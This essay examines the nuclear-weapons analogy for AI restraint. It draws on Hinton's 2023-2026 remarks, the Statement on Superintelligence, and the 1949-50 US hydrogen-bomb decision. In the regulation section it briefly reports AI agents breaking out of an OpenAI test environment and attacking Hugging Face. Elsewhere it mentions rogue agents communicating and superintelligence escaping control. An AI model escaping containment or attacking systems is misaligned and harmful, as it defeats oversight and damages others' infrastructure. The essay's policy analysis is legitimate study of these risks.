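# Nuclear weapons as an analogy for advanced AI: the argument for restraint in development

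## What the comparison claims and who makes it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the nuclear analogy is the argument that because something held for nuclear technology, it holds or should hold for AI. Advocates of restraint rely on it heavily. Restraint means deciding not to develop a technology, to delay it, or to stop at a certain level of capability. In the nuclear age, some people attempted restraint, some refused it, and some later regretted not trying it. People who want to speed up AI development cite the same history.

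Rebecca Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons appears to have "won out" over dozens of others. AI executives, scientists, government officials and peace campaigners all use it. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican in July 2026 urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races together.

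### Atomic bombs, H-bombs and fissile material

An atomic bomb, or fission weapon, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split nearby nuclei. The chain reaction continues only if enough material is packed closely enough together, an amount called the critical mass. A bomb designer therefore has to keep the material below that point until the moment of firing. The Hiroshima bomb shot one piece of uranium into another, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016). Modern weapons use chemical explosives to squeeze a single ball of metal until it is dense enough to sustain the chain reaction.

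Fissile material for weapons means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, while weapons-grade uranium typically contains 90 percent or more. Enrichment is slow and expensive because uranium's isotopes are almost identical chemically. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) identifies the shortage of these materials as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

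A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage, in which light hydrogen nuclei fuse into heavier ones. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers can keep adding more, and the yield has no fixed upper limit. The first full test, in November 1952, released the equivalent of 10.4 million tons of TNT, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts at about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. Because every hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to trigger it, a state without fissile material cannot build either kind.

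### How to test an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form: the two cases share certain features and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is nuclear history and the target is AI.

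An argument by analogy needs more than a long list of shared features. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and he concluded that they might well be inhabited. His similarities were real, but having a moon has little to do with whether a planet supports life. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for a good analogy. The shared features must have a clear connection to the outcome in the source case, and the target must have no critical difference that would break that connection. For nuclear history, this means asking whether the shared feature brought about the outcome in the nuclear case and whether it could do the same for AI.

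Not every analogy has to meet this standard. Benjamin Franklin knew of twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity, and he guessed that it would also be drawn to pointed metal, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the thirteenth. He could propose an experiment to test his guess. Nobody can rerun the 1940s, so anyone who argues from that decade has to show a causal link.

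The comparison can be used to argue that governments could limit who builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because they limited who built nuclear weapons. Both require a scarce physical input. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because fissile material is scarce and no bomb can be made without it, and training a frontier model likewise takes large numbers of advanced chips. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) criticizes the nuclear analogy but accepts that few actors have the necessary compute (computing power), and it puts the combined share of the United States and China at more than two thirds of the world's supply. So the argument holds, at least for building new models. It does not apply to models that already exist, because anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them, whereas every bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium.

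Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and military uses, but this similarity does not show that states can share peaceful AI while holding back the dangerous kind, as they did with nuclear power and the bomb. States could separate the two nuclear uses because they differ physically. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, far short of weapons grade. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI systems have no comparable dividing line, because the model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear division is less firm than they suggest, since the operator of a commercial enrichment plant can reconfigure it to make weapons material, as the Union of Concerned Scientists warns. Still, inspectors can measure a level of enrichment, and no equivalent measurement separates a safe AI model from a harmful one.

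### Five conclusions from the same history

People who agree that AI resembles nuclear weapons disagree about what to do next. They draw at least five different conclusions:

- Do not build it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has said this of the H-bomb.
- Build it later. Gibbons wants to buy time for the US government to address the threats that advanced AI poses.
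- Build it only under international control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes how Emery-Xu and colleagues revive a proposal of the 1940s that would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.
- Limit who has it. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also discusses, would have member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out.
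- Build it first. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Only people who say "do not build it" or "build it later" ask everybody to hold back. International control allows the work to go on under a single authority. Members of a club that limits access ask outsiders to hold back while they carry on themselves, and people who favour a race ask nobody to. An argument that supports one of these positions can easily undermine another. For instance, if the nuclear monopoly of 1945 made the world safer, that counts in favour of building first.

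Writers have drawn different lessons from the wartime bomb project. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) compares the reasons the bomb's makers gave, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history, with those AI developers give today, and finds them very similar. He concludes that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, will very probably be built if it is feasible. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues from the same project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. Both can be true. Tallarita's forecast is a reason to doubt that appeals to conscience will be enough, but it is not a reason to build superintelligence.

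### What scholars do with the comparison

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works in the fullest survey of this literature. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded those that mention the comparison without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, those that make no recommendation about AI, and those that only call for applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

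She sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where authors study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war. The second is international security, where authors borrow ideas about races and deterrence, although most deny that AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. In the third, authors look for models of international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, and mostly conclude that nobody should copy it directly. The fourth is domestic safety rules, where authors are the most optimistic and take lessons from the regulation of nuclear power.

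Hatz also records the standard criticisms. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon. It is digital and hard to detect, which makes monitoring difficult. Private companies lead its development, which is fast and uncertain, and experts disagree about its risks, whereas few disagreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. She answers that much of the literature does not depend on a close similarity between the two. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic competition, provides warnings about what not to do, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

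That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less useful to someone arguing for restraint. Her selection rules favour authors who had already found the comparison useful enough to base a recommendation on it, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is useful. None of the three functions shows that a policy would work. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which suggests that serious people can propose such things for AI, but the causal test is still needed to judge whether governments would accept them.

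People compare AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, and what side effects it has. The survey uses nuclear weapons as an example of a "critical strategic asset", a frame that draws attention to geopolitics, state races and proliferation. Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to industry and the distribution of income instead. The choice of analogy has some effect on policy, though perhaps a modest one. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured them.

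### The 2023 extinction statement and two critiques

The best-known pairing of AI with nuclear war is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

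Taken alone, the sentence is hardly an analogy, because it ranks AI among the worst dangers without drawing any inference from nuclear history. The inference comes in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI would need the same level of effort. This is a claim about what is needed, and it does not address what made nuclear cooperation possible or whether the same conditions hold for AI.

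Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2024, argue that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI outweigh the similarities. They list ten features that the two share and ten that belong to AI alone. Their main point is that AI development is too widespread to control. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Klyman and Piliero instead favour norms of behaviour, modelled on the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations.

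One answer is that a tally of ten against ten does not settle the question, for the same reason that Reid's planets did not. Private leadership of AI, for example, matters a great deal to a plan that relies on state secrecy and much less to a legal limit on the size of training runs. A better answer starts from the critics' own premises that governments can control compute and that preventing the misuse or spread of a finished model is "next to impossible". If both are true, the time to act is before anyone trains the model, as advocates of restraint have been saying. The critique is a much stronger objection to plans for containing AI after it exists.

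The other critique is about the kind of disaster people should imagine. *Today's AI Threat*, by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024; also carried by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation), objects to equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack. They argue that such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. AI looks to them more like nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun and harvests fail far from any explosion. The harm would come through slow and uncertain cascades, and they see the start of one in disinformation, political polarization and synthetic media.

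The critics have a point about the publicity, since the Center for AI Safety headed its press release with a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". But the statement itself makes no claim about speed, and it lists pandemics, which unfold over months, before nuclear war. Its preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found hard to voice, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and the press release also called for action on present harms. A slower disaster doesn't weaken the case for restraint and may strengthen it, because a gradual cascade offers no obvious moment at which to stop. The critique does count against arguments that need such a moment, for example a first test or first use after which everyone can see what has changed.

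## Hinton's remark on H-bombs and his other nuclear comparisons

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, a year after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. People attribute to him the view that nobody should have developed H-bombs. This is a paraphrase without an exact wording, date or occasion, so it isn't enough to establish what he thought it implied for AI. His recorded interviews are better evidence. Between May 2023 and November 2026, he repeatedly compared AI with nuclear weapons, more than once to explain why nobody would stop AI.

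### 2023: a war that everyone would lose

In May 2023 Hinton used nuclear war to argue that rivals could cooperate over AI. Every side would lose a nuclear war, and he thought every side would also lose if AI systems took over, so "we should be able to get agreement between China and the U.S." (BigDATAwire, 2023). At the end of that month he headed the list of signatories to the extinction statement, according to Fortune (2023).

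Hinton did not expect any agreement to stop the technology. Daniel (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* that Hinton called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic", although he thought the danger was existential and close. He said in the same month that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries compete. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft". That November he told The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" for a layperson to wish AI would go away, but that it was too useful for that to happen.

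A shared loss gives governments a reason to sign an agreement, but not a reason to hold back alone. A government that started a nuclear war could expect retaliation, so it had reason not to fire, regardless of what others had signed. A company that takes a chance on a dangerous AI system stands to gain a great deal if nothing goes wrong, and the rest of the world shares the loss if something does. The company may be tempted to take that chance even if it agrees with Hinton about the danger.

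The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads despite the shared danger of nuclear war, though the danger made both careful about using them. The precedent therefore supports the hope that states will cooperate to avoid a catastrophe with technology they already have, but gives much less reason to expect them to agree not to build it in the first place.

### 2025: a bomb has one use and AI has many

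By mid-2025 Hinton was using the bomb mainly as a contrast to AI. In a 16 June interview with the podcast host Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said that the atomic bomb "was really only good for one thing" and that its danger would have been obvious even without the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He said people would not stop developing AI because it would be "magnificent in healthcare and education" and would help almost any industry that uses data. He added that AI is good for battle robots, and that no country that sells weapons will want to stop developing it. He also pointed out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses.

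He went further a month later on a podcast, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that Hinton's argument pointed towards a worldwide disarmament treaty. "I don't think we can do that," Hinton answered. AI is "mostly very good", and it is also much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which "are only good for blowing things up". The one civil use he could think of was an attempt to extract natural gas in Colorado with nuclear explosions, which he said had not worked out too well. (The gas was too radioactive to sell.)

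Hinton still drew one precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear war. He thought that countries could work together in the same way to prevent an AI takeover, through joint research on how to make a superintelligent AI that "doesn't want to get rid of people". He saw no chance that they would agree to stop developing AI.

Hinton's contrast between a single-use weapon and a general-purpose technology is sound as far as the losses from restraint go. Hardly anybody outside the armed forces loses anything when a state gives up a weapon with one use, but giving up a general-purpose technology also hurts hospitals, schools and businesses, and they will object.

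Civilians would have lost nothing without the H-bomb, but the United States still built one, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France followed. Military rivalry was enough to get the weapon built, and Hinton's comment about battle robots suggests that AI developers would have military backing even if AI had no civilian use. So he is probably right that people will not stop AI, but its usefulness is only part of the reason, and an argument for restraint has to address military competition too.

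### 2026: superintelligence and regret

In autumn 2026 Hinton's public statements became more frequent and seemed, at first, harder to reconcile. He wrote in The Times in early September that it would be extremely unwise to develop superintelligence now, before scientists agree that people can control it and use it safely. According to a Russian report on the article, Vesti.ru's *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*, the article appeared a day before the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to bring a bill to Parliament. The bill, from the campaign group Control AI, would ban the creation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. More than 130 parliamentarians supported it, but the government did not, so it has little chance of becoming law.

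Later that month he told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The whole point of regulation is not to stop people developing things." By then, several leading AI companies had backed Anthropic's call to slow frontier development. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but not enough, and he asked for independent evaluators to test the models. In a 6 October interview, he again said that AI would not stop and that its risks were no reason to refuse to use it, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. He thought society might have only a year or two left to prepare.

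In the Guardian of 3 November, Hinton went further than he had before, saying that humanity might have been better off without AI. TechRadar used the remark as its headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout*, notes that Hinton also told the Guardian he was not an AI "doomer". The fuller Chinese translation in 新浪网's *AI教父”最新警告* (2026) includes his view that AI could still bring a wonderful future, and his gut feeling that people remain in control and can probably do something about the danger if they make an enormous effort.

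Hinton used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime bomb laboratory, when people asked why he worked on something that could do harm. The line was about pursuing whatever is "technically sweet". In the same interview, he now rejects the comparison with Oppenheimer because thousands of other scientists also worked on neural networks. But thousands of people worked on the bomb too. The better distinction is that Oppenheimer's laboratory belonged to one government programme, which a president could have cancelled, while research on neural networks was spread over many universities and companies in several countries, and nobody could have called it off.

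Since 2023, Hinton has consistently thought that AI as a whole is too useful, and the competition too strong, for anyone to stop it. But he now singles out superintelligence as something developers should not build yet, and he openly wonders whether developing AI at all was a mistake. These positions are compatible, because a person can regret a technology and expect it to continue while still asking for a ban on its most dangerous form.

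Hinton is less clear about speed. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, places him in what she calls the "slow it down, fast" camp after an interview that November. That is hard to reconcile with the image of a steering wheel and no brakes. In the interview, Hinton asked whether to join a relatively careful company in the hope that it gets there first or to try to slow everyone down. He was not convinced that fear of China justified carrying on.

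None of his practical proposals calls for halting development. He wants an independent agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to require strong statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before a company releases it. In October he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking. He also supports a plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for compulsory testing and common standards, according to 新浪网. President Trump opposes any global scheme for controlling AI, partly because rules might end the United States' lead over China. The two countries have not yet reached an agreement, despite the shared interest Hinton pointed to in 2023.

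### Restraint on one class within a useful technology

The H-bomb remark, whatever its original wording, supports a better argument than "AI is like a bomb, so stop AI". Somebody who regrets the H-bomb does not have to regret nuclear physics, which also gave the world power stations and radiotherapy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear physics had many good uses, and nearly all of them could go ahead without the H-bomb.
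2. The H-bomb was far more dangerous than the weapons that states already had, because its yield has no fixed upper limit.
3. Governments could therefore have refused the H-bomb, and kept the rest, at little cost to anyone.
4. Superintelligence is to the rest of AI as the H-bomb was to the rest of nuclear technology.
5. Governments can therefore refuse superintelligence, and keep the rest, at little cost to anyone.

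In this form, the argument holds despite Hinton's own 2025 objection. AI's many uses are a reason not to stop developing it, but they don't justify building every kind of AI. Chemistry currently has more uses than AI, and most countries have banned chemical weapons without giving up fertiliser or medicine.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute, makes a demand based on the same idea. Hinton signed it, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Prince Harry. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition would cover only superintelligence, and the statement begins by acknowledging that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity.

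The statement is milder than the H-bomb remark because it leaves room for superintelligence later, whereas saying that nobody should have built the H-bomb rejects it for good. In practice the difference could be small. Hinton told Bartlett that his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, expects people always to stay in control of AI, and that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is sure it would wipe everyone out. If experts remain that far apart, they won't reach a consensus, and the temporary ban will become permanent. Some signatories would probably accept that, but others might not have signed if the text had made this explicit.

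The statement shows that a demand for restraint can exempt the useful part of AI, at least on paper. Whether a government could put it into practice depends on step 4, where the comparison is weak on both the boundary of the class and the value of what lies beyond it.

### Whether superintelligence has a boundary

Engineers always knew whether they were working on a bomb with a fusion stage, even though designers also put small amounts of fusion fuel into fission bombs to boost them. An inspector would find it much harder to judge whether an AI system is "much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work". Somebody has to decide how much is "much" and how many kinds of work add up to "nearly all". AI models are also uneven, so a system could be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another for years.

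How developers might reach superintelligence is a bigger problem for a ban than the vague definition. Nobody could have built an H-bomb by improving a power station. The bomb took a separate programme with its own designs and tests, which a government could have cancelled while leaving the rest of its nuclear work untouched. A company might reach superintelligence without a separate programme, by making each general-purpose model better than the last for ordinary commercial reasons. A ban would then have to interrupt that work at some point, and companies would argue that the point was still a long way off.

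Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that laws often restrict something measurable in order to prevent something that is harder to measure, as speed limits do to prevent dangerous driving. A government could limit the compute used in a training run, which a company has to plan and pay for in advance. But developers keep learning to get more from the same compute, so the limit would have to fall over time. It would also need a margin for error, and a wide margin would catch some useful models.

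The automation of AI research could serve as another marker. Hinton thinks developers are close to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Kennedy describes this as the line that he and others do not want to cross without regulation and safety systems in place. Whether humans or AI systems do the research is easier to establish than how capable a system is, but companies are likely to approach the line gradually, by handing over one research task after another.

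The law on chemical weapons is a limited model for restricting superintelligence because it regulates dual-use chemicals largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use. This test works against people who intend harm, but Hinton's main fear is that superintelligence could escape the control of well-meaning developers, who would pass any such test.

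Approval on the FDA's model may be the best answer, because it does not require a definition of superintelligence. The regulator would approve a new model only if the developer supplied evidence that it does more good than harm. But Hinton describes approval before release, and some of the danger comes earlier. The AI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of a test environment at OpenAI. A regulator who reviewed models only when they were ready for sale would have been too late. Drug companies also need permission before they test a new compound on people. The equivalent for AI would be permission before a large training run. For the most capable models, that comes close to the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, with the burden of proof on the developer.

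### What a halt would cost

The case for restraining only superintelligence is strongest when weighed against what would be lost by stopping all AI development. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and long leases, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, though the total includes some unrelated items. Kennedy puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments alone at $1 trillion, although the company has yet to make a net profit.

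These figures measure different things. Users would lose a service if governments switched off existing models, which hardly anyone proposes. If developers only stopped training more capable models, users could keep what they have and would miss only the improvements. Investors are more exposed, because they are paying for data centres in the expectation of much greater demand, and some of that expectation surely rests on models far better than today's. Even a ban on superintelligence alone could therefore cost them a great deal. No private investor had a comparable stake in the H-bomb, so "at little cost to anyone" is harder to defend in step 5 than in step 3.

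A more serious objection is that an H-bomb is only a bigger bomb, while superintelligence would be a general-purpose technology, perhaps the most useful one ever. Refusing the H-bomb did not mean giving up possible cures for disease, as refusing superintelligence might. Hinton himself talks of "radical abundance" if people manage the risks.

One reply is that much of AI's benefit may not require superintelligence. When Hinton lists what AI is good for, he usually mentions health care, education and more efficient industry, and less capable systems can help with all of these. Nobody knows how much such systems can do, though, and some problems may require superintelligence.

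The other reply is that the Statement on Superintelligence asks for a delay, and a delay postpones the benefits without destroying them. A simple calculation shows when that would be worth it. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *q* the chance if they wait, and *c* the share of the benefits that waiting would cost. Count a catastrophe as worth nothing. Building now is then worth (1 − *p*) of the full benefit and waiting is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*), so waiting is better whenever

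*c* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. If the risk is 20 percent now and waiting would cut it to 10, a delay is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about 11 percent of AI's benefits. If waiting would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, the limit is about 5 percent. Over a long future, a ten-year delay might lose much less than that. Somebody with a fatal illness would see it differently, because the benefits of the next ten years may be the only ones that can help them.

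The calculation also shows that delay is justified only if it lowers the risk. Otherwise, *p* equals *q* and no sacrifice is worth making. To lower the risk, the time must be used for research that makes superintelligence safer, and less careful developers must not use it to catch up. Advocates of a ban therefore need an argument about how people would use the delay, as well as one about the danger. Hinton has at least part of that argument, since he told Kennedy that people are putting nowhere near enough effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.

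### Huang's attack on the predictions

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, and he called the estimate "not grounded on science". Huang said in the same interview that AI labs which lack control should not ship their products, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

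Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that rogue AI agents had now learned to talk to each other, which people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier.

Huang is right about the number, which Hinton himself described to Bartlett as "just gut." Hinton also said that anyone who claimed to know what would happen was talking nonsense. He has made bad forecasts, too. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists. But Huang's "all" is an exaggeration, because Hinton backed neural networks for decades while most of his field thought they would never work. A gut estimate can also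 be too low as easily as too high, so Huang would need evidence of his own to show that the risk is small. Nvidia's income depends on the AI boom, while Hinton no longer has a financial stake in AI, according to The New Yorker. This does not make Huang wrong, but it is a reason to examine his reassurance carefully.

The bus comparison shows that people can sensibly refuse a risk without knowing its exact size. But it leaves out what makes restraint difficult, which is that people who decline to build superintelligence are still exposed if anyone else builds it. A passenger who stays off the bus is safe and can usually take the next one with little inconvenience. To protect themselves from superintelligence, the people who refuse would have to stop others from building it, and those others may not believe that it will end in disaster.

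Both sides of the H-bomb dispute accepted that the weapon could destroy a city. As Hinton told Bartlett, anyone could see what an atomic bomb was, and the H-bomb was a far larger one. The two sides disagreed about whether having it would make their country safer. Governments did not agree on restraint then, and agreement is harder to reach for superintelligence because people still dispute whether it is dangerous.

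## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. The test surprised nearly everyone in government, although most US atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years and it came four years and six weeks after the first American test. Herbert York, a physicist who became the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most of the proposed responses amounted to more uranium and more bombs. But a few scientists and politicians wanted to develop the H-bomb, then known as the Super, as fast as possible. Theorists had studied it for seven years without any practical result. Anyone who thinks nobody should have developed H-bombs, as Hinton reportedly does, is taking a side in the argument that followed.

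### The General Advisory Committee's report

The question went first to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme. The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and technical managers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb.

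The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed the hydrogen bomb but supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, it asked for more fissile material, atomic bombs for use on the battlefield, and work on fission bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel. The Statement on Superintelligence would similarly rule out one class of AI and allow the rest.

The General Advisory Committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The committee saw no limit to the weapon's power except the difficulty of delivering it, and knew of no non-military use for it. It also thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked. That point later became the basis for the most promising proposal for restraint.

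All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, but they split over what the United States should promise, and they explained their reasons in two annexes.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed the majority annex, and they wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that the only reason to have such a bomb was to devastate a vast area at one blow, so deciding to use it would mean deciding to slaughter civilians, and it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building a Super, and that if Soviet forces ever used one, the large US stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They believed that by declining to build it, the United States could set an example and put some limit on "the totality of war".

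The six wrote in their annex that a super bomb "should never be produced". But in the next sentence they said that mankind would be better off without a demonstration "until the present climate of world opinion changes", which sounds more like a delay. A lawyer pressed Oppenheimer on this in 1954, at the hearing that ended his access to nuclear secrets. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", but he conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

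The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They used harsher language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted the president to declare that starting such a programme would be wrong, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect any test. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with atomic bombs.

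Fermi and Rabi did not spell out what should happen if the Soviet Union refused, but the main report records that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal that both sides renounce the weapon. A Soviet refusal would therefore have released the United States from the minority's policy but not the majority's. The majority was betting that an example would influence Stalin, or that it would not matter much if it didn't. Fermi and Rabi were proposing a deal whose breach would be visible. In the hearing transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Fermi summarized his view as "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born".

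### The case for building and Truman's decision

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, made the first recorded recommendation for a crash programme on 5 October. He called for a "quantum jump" and an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon lobbied for the same thing, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who sent the president a 5,000-word brief. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gives this account in The New York Review of Books (1982).

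The advocates mainly argued that the Soviet Union would get the weapon sooner or later, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between the Super and any other weapon. Teller had made a version of the main argument in 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He added that international control would have a firmer basis once everyone knew the full extent of the danger.

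The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, put it more soberly. They said that a Soviet H-bomb without an American one would be "intolerable" and that American abstention would not stop anybody else, though they did not ask for a crash programme. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, found this hard to answer. After talking to Oppenheimer and Conant, he could not see why they expected the Soviet Union to follow an American example of restraint. Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer, says that neither man ever gave solid reasons for that hope.

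The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In a November memorandum to Truman, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they said they could not finally resolve the question themselves. Truman appointed a committee of Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed a crash programme. The committee met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and, when everyone nodded, said, "In that case, we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

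Truman's conclusion does not follow from their answer alone. The majority annex had conceded that the Soviet Union might build a Super, but argued that atomic bombs would still be enough to deter its use. Justifying the decision to go ahead required showing why atomic bombs would not be enough. The Joint Chiefs asserted that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a Super when the United States did not, and Truman did not read the analysis that came with the recommendation.

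Truman played the decision down in public. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the superbomb. His instructions to Lilienthal that day were also limited, at least on paper. He asked the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, at a pace to be agreed with the Department of Defense (Truman, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

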